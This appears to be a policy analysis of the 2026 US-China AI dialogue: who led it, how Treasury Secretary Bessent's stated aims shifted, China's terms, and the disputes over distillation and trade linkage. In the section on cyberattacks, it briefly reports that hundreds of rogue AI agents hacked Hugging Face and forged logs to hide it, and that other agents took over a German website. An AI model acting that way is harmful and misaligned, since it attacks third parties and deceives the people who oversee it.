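A dialogue under Cairncross would soon have needed a new leader. Axios reported that he was leaving on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its sources said the departure was amicable and that he did not want to serve another two years. But Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for his exit because he lacked the credentials. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, had already left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

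### The arms control bureau and the NSA

The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability handles weapons agreements, the risk that a crisis will escalate, and emerging technology. The Asia Society calls it the natural home for the arms control side of an AI dialogue, and autonomous weapons were among the topics the press reported in May.

The bureau seems less suited to discussing how to test commercial models and when to release them. Arms control usually concerns weapons that governments own, whereas private companies build frontier models and sell access to them. The Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would work with so much commercial interest at stake. Neither government put its arms control officials in charge of the 2024 Geneva talks.

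The NSA, by contrast, knows a great deal that it can't discuss. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and its director also leads US Cyber Command. The Asia Society judges that the NSA has more bureaucratic influence than any other agency involved in the June order and will insist on a major role in assessing models. But because the NSA spies on China, it would have trouble convincing Chinese officials that its questions were only about safety. The Asia Society does not consider it a logical participant in the first stages of the talks, at least until their scope becomes clearer.

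The Energy Department also has experts a delegation could use. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. According to the Asia Society, no other part of the government had run ongoing classified evaluations of frontier models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a danger, so such misuse may be one of the easier subjects for technical exchange.

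### The vacant post of AI czar

A White House adviser on AI, or "AI czar", might have brought these agencies together. Sacks had held that post until March 2026, and it was still vacant when Bessent took on the China talks. The Asia Society hoped a successor would connect the government with industry and become a focal point for talks with other countries.

Trump did not announce that he would name a new AI czar until the weekend of the New York talks in September. He also announced an "AI Force", which surprised his advisers, according to Curi's *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (2026). The possible candidates for czar included Cairncross and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*,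 2026). Trump said Clayton would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and other groups, but did not list foreign governments.

Even if Sacks had stayed, he might not have wanted to lead talks on AI safety. He favoured light regulation, and in July he dismissed the alarm over Moonshot's new model as the "Kimi Panic".

### The case against the Treasury

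The Treasury, like the other candidates, has weaknesses as the lead agency. It has no tradition of leading on AI, and the Asia Society warned that Bessent's small staff would be stretched by coordinating all the agencies that wanted to take part in the talks. Luke Pettit, Bessent's point person on AI, is well placed to deal with an attack on a bank but much less well placed to judge a laboratory's evidence that it can control its model.

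This lack of knowledge could matter more in AI talks than in a tariff negotiation. If China offered to report serious AI incidents, someone on the American side would have to decide which model behaviour counted as serious and what evidence a report should contain. A negotiator who got these details wrong might not find out until the first emergency.

Bessent also could not easily get the missing expertise from elsewhere. CAISI was the obvious source, but its leadership kept changing. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, had also not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both groups attended. These officials would have started without the kind of working relationship Bessent had with He Lifeng.

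Bessent's influence on AI also depended heavily on his access to Wiles, who coordinated the agencies on AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. She is no longer chief of staff. A dialogue that relies on one Treasury secretary and a few aides could lapse as easily as the Geneva channel did.

Still, a technical official would probably have struggled more. The director of CAISI can explain how to test a model, but can't promise that American companies will share the results or that Trump will honour an agreement. Bessent can at least take such a promise to the President. The turnover at CAISI supports this argument as well as the objection, because Chinese officials would have had little reason to rely on a negotiator the White House might dismiss within days. Adding experts to a political delegation is also much easier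 than giving an expert political authority.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, recommend such a mixed delegation, with officials who match the rank of their Chinese counterparts and qualified experts from the relevant agencies. But they want the talks to be a regular exchange of technical practices in which neither side trades concessions, which leaves little need for a trade negotiator. Their advice therefore supports adding experts to Bessent's team more strongly than it supports having him lead it.

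The talks drew some expertise from outside the government. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. One of Chen's sources said he sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. He could help each side understand what the other might accept, but he could not replace the government staff who would carry out an agreement.

### China's choice of negotiator

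China also had to choose between authority over trade and knowledge of technology. He Lifeng was the obvious match for Bessent, but Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, was mainly responsible for technology policy. Ding coordinates policy on AI and semiconductors and is a confidant of Xi, according to Chen. Ding also belongs to the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which ranks above the wider Politburo, where He Lifeng sits. On paper, Ding combined high rank with responsibility for technology better than anyone on the American list.

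Two lower-ranking officials had narrower qualifications. Yin Hejun, the science minister, would have been a natural counterpart for Kratsios. Liao Min, the vice finance minister, worked on the economic side and took part in the spring preparations. His rank made him better suited to preparing the talks than to leading them opposite a US cabinet secretary.

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander also repeated a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi. Cai is effectively Xi's chief of staff and has influence over the Cyberspace Administration, China's AI regulator. They worried that his presence would make the first meeting political instead of technical.

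Beijing chose He, who led the Chinese delegation in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry counted the meeting as the eighth round of those consultations. The Asia Society had predicted that each government's choice of where to house the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. By that test, both treated AI as part of their economic relationship, although convenience may explain the choice just as well.

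The choice of He Lifeng left China with much the same gap as the United States. He has allies in the economic planning agency, but the cyberspace regulator, the security services and the military answer to others. China also has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, though several of its members test models. If both leaders wanted their experts to work together, they would first have to decide which Chinese body should work with CAISI.

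### Who attended in New York and Shenzhen

No full list of either delegation in New York seems to be public. Xinhua, Reuters and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), named only Bessent, Greer and He as taking part. None of them named a technical or security official from either country.

Experts may still have attended. One of Chen's sources said on 4 September that Kratsios and Yin could attend, but the sources cautioned that the list of participants was not final. A source told AFP that working-level meetings might continue on 21 September. Those meetings would have suited specialists, but AFP did not report who would take part. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, does not appear in these accounts. The Asia Society had said it would watch for him as a sign of how Beijing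 meant to approach the dialogue.

Bessent was due to travel to China for the Shenzhen summit in November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. His travel plans do not show which technical or security officials joined the discussions there. Two days before the summit, public statements did not identify who would staff the proposed channel for reporting AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those staff would need the technical knowledge to understand a warning and the authority to act on it quickly.

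## What Bessent said the talks were for

In May 2026 Bessent said the AI talks would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November he described their purpose more broadly, as guarding the United States and China against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings between them. His main argument changed much less. He said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead in AI, so the United States had to stay ahead. Chinese officials gave other reasons for participating, and the evidence only partly supports Bessent's explanation.

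### The CNBC interview, 14 May

Bessent first described the talks in a pre-recorded interview with CNBC's Joe Kernen on the first day of the Beijing summit. He said the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). CNBC wrote that the countries had unveiled the protocol, but Bessent described it as still to be set up.

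Much of the concern was about Mythos. According to The Daily Signal, officials had warned that criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Bessent's stated goal is harder to achieve than it sounds, because a protocol that kept the most capable models from criminals would have to limit the publication of open-weight models. Bessent did not say whether he wanted that.

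He also told Kernen that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because "we are in the lead", and he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. He called keeping the US lead "of utmost importance". He did not want to "stifle innovation", and said the government's job was to get the most innovation and the highest level of safety.

Bessent then said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". It isn't clear whether he was describing a goal of the talks or of American policy in general. If he meant the talks, China's role would apparently have been to accept practices Americans had written.

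### The Economic Club of New York, 23 June

At a gala dinner in New York in June, Bessent said, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth reported that Bessent ranked this above concerns about safety or job losses. Bessent also said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead."

None of this was in the speech as prepared for delivery, which the Treasury published as *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*. That text lists AI among several industries, including semiconductors and shipbuilding, that are "sources of national power" and in which America must lead, but it does not mention AI talks with China. Bessent must have added the remarks on the night, perhaps in answer to a question, so his ranking of the risks may have been improvised. But in Beijing he had already made much the same argument about the American lead.

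The prepared text helps explain his May remark about American values. One of its five principles is that America "will write the rules of the next economy", because a country that does not help write them will answer to those that did. Bessent's examples were stablecoins and new payment systems, and he did not apply the principle to AI. Still, someone who thinks of standards this way would probably see an exchange of best practices with China partly as a contest over whose practices the rest of the world adopts.

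### Three statements in September

On 8 September, at an event held by the news site Breitbart, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Gonzalez (2026) grouped the remark with other officials' complaints about Chinese companies and took it as a sign of anxiety in Washington that Beijing might be catching up.

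Eight days later he sounded more conciliatory. In a written statement published by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, he still began by calling the United States the leader in AI, then said it was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models, which addressed the gap he had left in May.

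Bessent did not explain "bifurcation". In discussions of trade and technology, the word usually means a split into two blocs, each with its own suppliers, standards and products. Such a split is at least as much a commercial concern as a safety one, and an odd concern for a government that restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. He may have meant only that the two countries' safety practices should not become too different.

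On the evening of 20 September, Bessent and Greer spoke to reporters at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters after meeting He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) also quoted him as saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the top two AI powers was very important, as it was in "any cross-border activity". The United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

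The comparison with other cross-border activity seems natural for a Treasury secretary. Financial regulators in different countries exchange information about banks because trouble in one country can spread to another. They can do this even when their banks compete and their governments have little trust in each other on other matters.

### The speech of 10 November

Bessent gave his fullest account of the talks' purpose in a speech at the annual gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), a nonprofit that promotes exchanges between the two countries. Most of the speech was about the economic relationship, which is how NCUSCR (2026) described it. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's text, reports that he discussed the new Board of Trade and Board of Investment before AI. He said the United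 States had begun the AI dialogue at Trump's direction.

The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They would also set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

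Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. He said their interests would not always coincide and that they would have to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He also expected that they would need to manage new kinds of risk together as the technology advanced, so he seems to have seen his list as a starting point.

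Reporters covered the speech very differently. Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), an Associated Press story, covered trade and did not mention the AI dialogue. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presented the dialogue as friendly and reported the two general aims. It left out model testing, human judgment and the warning about illusions, so readers would have learned little about what the dialogue would do.

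### How the stated purposes changed

The table lists each purpose by the date on which Bessent first stated it in public.

| Purpose | First stated | What became of it by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful models from non-state actors | 14 May | Absent from reports of his later statements on the talks |
| Develop best practices | 14 May | Became an exchange of methods for testing models before release |
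| Spread American practices and values | 14 May | Absent from reports of the November speech |
| Avoid shared risks | 16 September | Repeated on 20 September as "common threats", and again in November |
| Avoid "bifurcation" of the two systems | 16 September | Replaced by preventing a "misunderstanding" between them |
| Make the two AI powers more open with each other | 20 September | Continued in the plan for incident alerts |
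| Keep human judgment in command | 10 November | New in that speech |

Sharing best practices was the only goal Bessent mentioned in both May and November. In May he used "best practices" to mean keeping models out of the wrong hands and possibly exporting American values. In November he spoke of an exchange, which implies that China also has methods worth learning.

The largest change was in where he saw the danger coming from. In May it came from non-state actors, and the two governments could cooperate against them. By late September he also wanted the governments to be more open with each other, which makes sense only if one country's AI could harm the other or one government could misread what the other was doing. Non-state actors may still have been on the agenda in November, since "shared risks" is broad enough to include them.

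Replacing "bifurcation" with "misunderstanding" also changed the meaning. Whether two countries' AI industries are separate does not determine whether they misread each other, for example by mistaking an accident for an attack. A telephone line helps with misreadings but does not stop the industries from separating. The November wording therefore fit what the two governments had agreed in September, and it no longer implied that Washington might relax its technology controls.

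### The argument from the American lead

Bessent's remarks in May and June amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The United States is ahead of China in AI.
2. China is willing to talk because it is behind.
3. If the United States lost its lead, it would also lose the talks, or would have to hold them on worse terms.
4. The talks must therefore not cost the United States its lead.

Bessent stated the first two steps outright. The third is a fair reading of his doubt that the countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. The fourth is what "so we have to stay ahead" means in practice for a negotiator, though he has not said it in those words.

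He also had a simpler argument for the same conclusion. If being overtaken by China is the biggest risk in AI, the United States should not give up its lead to reduce a smaller one, whatever China's reasons for talking. His policy therefore depends less on his claim about Chinese motives than it first appears. But the claim makes the policy easier to defend, because he can tell people who want to race China that racing makes the talks possible.

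The shorter argument depends entirely on how he ranks the risks, and the reports of his remarks include no reason for the ranking. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI would reject that ranking, because an uncontrollable system would endanger both countries, whichever built it. Bessent's phrase "shared risks" suggests dangers of this kind and is hard to reconcile with his claim to the Breitbart audience that nothing else would matter if China won.

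By November he had at least stopped emphasizing the argument. Reports of that speech quote him on "the responsibilities of leadership", but not on American superiority as the reason for China's interest. The Chinese ambassador also spoke at the dinner, so Bessent may have left the argument out to be polite.

### What the argument allows and rules out

Incident alerts fit the argument well. One government can warn another that a model has behaved dangerously without handing over the model or explaining how to build one. An alert might reveal an embarrassing failure or a weakness that an attacker could use, but it would do little to help a Chinese company catch up.

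Whether to exchange testing methods is harder to decide. General advice on how to run a safety test reveals little. But a good test of whether a model can break into computers contains difficult hacking problems, and a developer could use similar problems to train a more capable model. By Bessent's argument, the US could share the general advice but would probably keep the most revealing tests secret, like the classified American cyber benchmark.

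Testing before release also takes time. A voluntary scheme need not slow a company that refuses to cooperate, but a binding rule that delayed American models for months would be much harder to reconcile with Bessent's argument. Stricter rules for keeping human judgment "in command" could also slow development more. The phrase could mean anything from a person approving a weapon's use to people checking work that AI systems now do by themselves.

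The administration has flatly rejected industry calls for an agreed slowdown, according to Curi and Caputo. The Yeshiva World's *“NO ILLUSIONS”: Bessent Unveils New U.S.-China Channel On “Superintelligence”* pointed out that Bessent made no commitment in November to limit the pace of development. His argument seems to rule out an agreed slowdown, but its four steps alone do not, because the American lead would stay roughly the same if both countries stopped at the same time and kept their word.

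To reject even a mutual slowdown, Bessent must also assume that China would cheat, or would use the time to catch up by copying American models. The administration worries about copying, and Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation. Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up, Sedensky reported. But the administration's objection then depends on whether anyone could verify and enforce a slowdown. Negotiators could at least discuss that practical question, whereas treating every slowdown as a surrender of the lead rules out that discussion.

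Trump has been less definite about guardrails in general. He told CBS, in an interview released on 8 November, that he had no objection to guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. According to The Yeshiva World, he also said China had no such restrictions. That is at best an exaggeration, since China's Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services.

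### Why China might want to talk

According to Remler, Mythos dismayed Chinese technologists, which gives some support to Bessent's explanation of China's interest. A country that suddenly sees how far behind it is may well want to learn what its rival can do.

However, the United States was also ahead in 2024, and Chinese officials were still not eager to discuss safety in Geneva. If the American lead matters, it is probably because Mythos made it a visible danger to Chinese computers. If so, China joined the talks because of a particular threat, and it might stay interested even if its own models improved.

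The events of the summer are also weak evidence against Bessent's theory, which suggests that China's interest in talks would weaken as the gap narrowed. Moonshot's K3 alarmed Washington in July, and by September officials were anxious that China might be catching up, but Beijing still sent He Lifeng to New York. The evidence is weak because Lutnick's testers found K3 inferior to the best American models.

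The United States wanted talks even though it was ahead, which also counts against the claim that a leading country would not want them. If China were ahead, it could have its own worries about what American models might do.

China may have other motives for the talks. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. Formal talks with Washington give China some of that equal status even if they produce no agreement. Chinese officials may still hope for relief from export controls. The safety work in Shanghai also suggests that some Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously for their own reasons.

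China could have all of these motives at once, and it has no reason to rank them in public. Bessent may be right that the American lead helped bring China to the talks, but he has given no evidence that it was the main reason. If China came for status or for relief from export controls, the United States could keep its lead and still lose the talks by refusing to treat China as an equal.

### What China said it wanted

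Chinese officials described the talks as a meeting of equals from the start. In May, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on both developing and governing AI, according to Seth. He said the aim was for AI to contribute to human civilisation and the common welfare of other countries. He did not say that either country was ahead.

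On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, made a more specific demand. It said the United States must prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks could take place. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) noted that the account often signals official thinking. Its posts are still weaker evidence than a foreign ministry statement, because the government can disown them.

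According to the post, the two sides must also jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Bessent's position is weakest on this distinction. Limits on open-weight models, for example, could both keep dangerous tools from criminals and protect the American lead. A Chinese negotiator who had heard Bessent call China's progress the biggest risk in AI would have good reason to ask which of these purposes an American proposal served.

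Each government accused the other of regulating too little. Trump said that China had no restrictions, while Yuyuantantian, in its demand, assumed that American companies faced weaker rules than Chinese ones. The Chinese complaint had some basis when it came to federal rules for testing models, because the June executive order was voluntary. It was still voluntary when Bessent met He Lifeng in New York three weeks after the post, so either Beijing had dropped its condition or it did not consider the meeting substantive.

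Beijing was no keener than Washington on an agreed slowdown. In the week before the New York meeting, the foreign ministry pushed back against American AI companies' calls to slow down, according to Curi and Caputo. Lim links the ministry's rebuke to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Guo replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Beijing might therefore have been suspicious of an American offer to slow down too, at least if the offer relied on Amodei's reasoning.

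After the September summit, a reporter asked Guo whether a two-country dialogue marked a shift towards the American approach. He answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). But he also called the dialogue part of building a relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". China had taken the same position in Geneva, so the dialogue supplemented its support for the UN's role rather than replacing it.

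The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, came closest to Bessent's language. In a Newsweek interview published on 30 September, he said the next round of talks would help to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which overlaps with Bessent's original concern about non-state actors. He went further than Bessent by calling on the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". He did not say what the brakes would be, but his ministry's hostility to a slowdown suggests he did not mean one. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) also quotes his warning against an "iron curtain" around the technology.

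Xie and Bessent both spoke of reciprocity at the November gala, but their governments mean different things by it. Bessent used the word mainly about trade, where he thinks China sells too much and buys too little. Beijing also applies it to AI, where it means rules that bind American companies as much as Chinese ones. Bessent could accept that principle fairly easily for incident alerts, but it would be harder for him to accept for standards, because he thinks America should write them.

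### Whether talking is wise

Soon after the Beijing summit, Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks. He wanted the two leading innovators to discuss "parameters" for some kind of international agreement, and thought AI threatened China's culture as much as America's. This went well beyond anything Bessent has proposed, since an exchange of best practices would not be binding.

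Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, wanted more detail about the talks but did not oppose them. He thought the two most powerful countries needed some baseline relationship, and he was worried about where AI was heading. Bessent had partly answered Kim by November, when he named the activities he expected, but he still had not said publicly which testing methods the United States would share or which decisions had to stay with people.

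Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was much more doubtful. He did not think China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. This objection applies more to sharing detailed tests than to sharing alerts, which contain little worth stealing. Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead suggests that he shares some of Blumenthal's concern.

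Blumenthal's point about trust is harder to answer. An alert system is useful only if each government reports its own accidents honestly, and either could stay silent about a failure, or play it down, to protect its companies. If China stayed silent, the United States would know no less than it does now, unless American officials took the silence as proof that nothing had happened. That risk seems manageable as long as they keep monitoring Chinese AI by other means. Distrust of China is a weaker reason to refuse an alert line than to refuse an agreement that depends on Chinese restraint.

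## How the trade negotiations shaped the agenda

The trade negotiations largely set the timetable for the AI talks, and they help explain why the United States treated distillation as a form of theft. They explain much less about the safety topics, because almost any American negotiator would have wanted to discuss issues such as cyberattacks. There seems to be no public evidence that either government traded a concession on AI for one on trade. The closest is Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed a chip restriction to avoid a quarrel with China.

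### Three reported agendas

Neither government seems to have published an agenda, so three press reports are the best guide to it. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal described the topics under consideration, as summarised by The Decoder. On 4 September Chen, citing an anonymous source, reported what the American side wanted to raise. On 16 September Curi and Caputo published Bessent's own statement and a broader list from people familiar with the plans.

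The table asks whether each topic was there because of the trade channel, meaning Bessent's standing negotiations with He Lifeng.

| Topic | Reported | Does the trade channel explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour in AI models | 6 May | No. This is a standard safety concern |
| Autonomous weapons | 6 May | No. An arms control official would have been likelier to raise it |
| Attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools | 6 May | No, though the Treasury had its own worries about banks |
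| A hotline between the governments | 6 May | No. Governments set up hotlines for many kinds of emergency |
| Monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks | 4 September | No |
| Labs that "police themselves" and share information | 4 September | No, though it suits an administration that dislikes regulation |
| Distillation | 4 September | Partly. Other officials complained about it too, but Bessent made it a trade complaint |
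| Shared risks | 16 September | No |
| Open-weight and closed-weight models | 16 September | Partly. The subject concerns both safety and competition |
| Trade, rare earths and other economic issues | 16 September | Yes, entirely |

The three reports are separate documents, so a topic missing from a later one had not necessarily been dropped. Autonomous weapons do not appear in either September report, but military uses of AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in November. The changes between May and September are therefore weak evidence that trade officials displaced safety topics. The additions are more informative, because distillation and the economic issues were missing from the May list and a trade negotiator would be expected to raise them.

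Open-weight models are harder to classify as either a safety issue or a trade issue. They worry people who want to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. But Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that American companies have also been turning to Chinese open-weight models, partly because they can be cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed systems. A safety official and a trade official might therefore both propose limits on open-weight models, for different reasons.

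### Cyberattacks and labs that police themselves

According to Chen's source, the United States wanted to work with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also floated the idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks.

Events that year had made the subject urgent. In July, nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face and forged logs to try to hide it. In the spring, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents. Both incidents involved American models, so China had as much reason as the United States to ask for better monitoring. Washington also worried that a future Chinese model might match Mythos at hacking, and Chinese companies had already unveiled products they described as similar to it.

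None of this is a trade complaint. Cyberattacks don't involve tariffs or market access, and a national security adviser or a diplomat would have had the same reasons to raise them. Beijing's interest did not depend on trade either. In the week before Chen's report, China's cyberspace regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

Self-policing would work better for some labs than for others. Developers of closed-weight models can look for users who seem to be planning attacks and warn other companies, but developers of open-weight models can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Many leading Chinese labs release open-weight models, so they would often have less to report even if they cooperated fully. American labs might supply most of the information, although Chinese labs could still report on customers who use their models through online services.

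The proposal fit both governments' public position on regulation. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in early September, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement meant to discourage new rules written specifically for AI. Chen called this a rare case of the two countries agreeing on technology. But a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television had just demanded proof that American labs were subject to the same safety and audit rules as Chinese ones, and a promise by the labs to monitor themselves would not have provided it.

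### Distillation as a dispute between the governments

Bessent described distillation in trade terms. "You can't use counterfeit goods," he told Fox Business on 21 July, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said that Chinese developers had sent "hundreds of millions of hits" to American models to reconstruct how they worked, and that investigators were finding American watermarks in many Chinese models. He also raised the possibility of requiring companies to tell customers when they used Chinese AI.

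The next day he wrote on X that when Chinese firms' covert copying crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled technology. The administration had previously considered adding Chinese AI labs to it because of the risks of open-source models. Bessent was now threatening to do so for a different reason, which makes it harder for Beijing to know how its labs could stay off the list.

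Bessent could not have carried out the whole threat himself, because the Treasury administers sanctions but Commerce runs the Entity List. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, suggested a new presidential order to create sanctions for distillation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions. A follow-up article there recommended starting with the Entity List and building up to those sanctions. It argued that companies' own defences can't solve the problem, because Chinese labs gain a lot from copying and lose very little.

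China also treated the accusation as a trade matter. Its commerce ministry replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), opposing the politicisation of "technology trade issues" and saying the accusations lacked evidence. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to have been copied from them. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

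The ministry's argument about timing is fairly weak, because a company can distil from an earlier American model, or from a new one for a few weeks near the end of its own training. Its point about American startups is better, since it shows that sanctions would also hurt US businesses. But the ministry did not explain why it called the accusation of distillation baseless while also calling distillation a common practice.

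The same statement threatened "all measures necessary" in response to serious harm and asked the United States to strengthen dialogue on AI. It did not say that sanctions would end the talks, but it would have given American officials reason to think that sanctioning a lab in August might spoil the September meeting.

Another American negotiator would very probably have raised distillation, since the complaint did not begin with Bessent or depend on the trade channel. The White House science office had made the accusation in April, and its director, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot AI by name. The State Department also cabled its posts around the world telling diplomats to draw attention to the practice, according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

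The trade channel better explains how Bessent framed the copying of AI models. The science office had complained partly that copying strips out a model's safeguards. A negotiator concerned with that danger might ask Chinese labs to test their models and restore the missing protections, while one concerned with theft would ask them to stop copying or threaten to punish them. Bessent's public warnings in July were mostly about theft, a long-standing issue in trade talks with China. The first chapter of the Phase One trade agreement that Trump signed with China in 2020 covers intellectual property.

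Beijing had a possible threat of its own. While Bessent was warning of sanctions, it was considering limits on foreign access to technology from some leading Chinese AI developers, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). Such limits would hurt American startups that rely on those developers' models. But they might also make it harder for criminals to get powerful models, which was the purpose Bessent had given for the talks in May.

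### How issue linkage could work

Issue linkage means negotiating several matters together, so that a government can concede on one in exchange for a gain on another. By September 2026, the United States and China each had several things the other wanted.

The most urgent issue was the trade truce, which capped US tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent after they had briefly exceeded 100 per cent. It was due to expire on 10 November, and Al Jazeera put it at the top of the agenda for the New York meeting. Washington also wanted more rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, which are used in products from cars to advanced semiconductors. Two days before the meeting, a senior American official said China's performance on its promise to restore supplies had "not been up to par".

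China had long wanted fewer US restrictions on advanced chips. The United States licensed the sale of some older ones to China, including Nvidia's H200, and could approve more or fewer sales. Bessent could also offer to drop his threat to sanction Chinese labs.

The two governments could combine these issues in different ways. China might tell its labs to stop distilling American models in return for a US promise not to sanction the labs, which would keep the exchange within AI. China might also speed up its mineral exports in return for more H200 licences, or agree to report AI accidents in return for lower tariffs. Only the last deal would exchange an AI safety measure for a trade concession, and people worried about linkage have most reason to fear that kind of deal.

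The trade channel already handled complaints that went well beyond tariffs, so adding AI to it was a smaller step than it might seem. After Bessent's July video call with He Lifeng, a source told Axios that China had adopted measures that created risks for American firms and sought to "deter lawful U.S. national security actions". The source said the United States had raised this repeatedly in the "trade and economic channel" and warned of consequences. That week, the administration also announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security.

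### TikTok and the affiliates rule

Bessent and He had also dealt with technology disputes in their trade talks. In Madrid in September 2025, they negotiated over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as part of talks on tariffs and investment. An American law required ByteDance to sell the app's US business or see it banned on national security grounds, because Congress feared that Beijing could obtain users' data or influence what they saw. Bessent announced a framework for moving the business to American-controlled ownership, and Trump and Xi discussed it by telephone a few days later.

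The dispute over the affiliates rule that autumn was a clearer case of linkage. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Before then, a listed firm could often get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. The rule also burdened American exporters, who would have to find out who owned their customers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology companies, warned in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) that firms could end up "chasing ownership records" when the administration wanted them to move quickly on AI.

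Ten days after the United States issued the affiliates rule, China announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports. Trump and Xi then reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its new controls, each for a year. The United States had justified the rule, an export control, on national security grounds, but suspended it to get access to minerals.

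The suspension was a trade concession made when nobody was negotiating about distillation, but it probably also weakened Bessent's July 2026 threat to punish distillation. If Commerce had put a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List that month, the listing would not automatically have covered the lab's subsidiaries.

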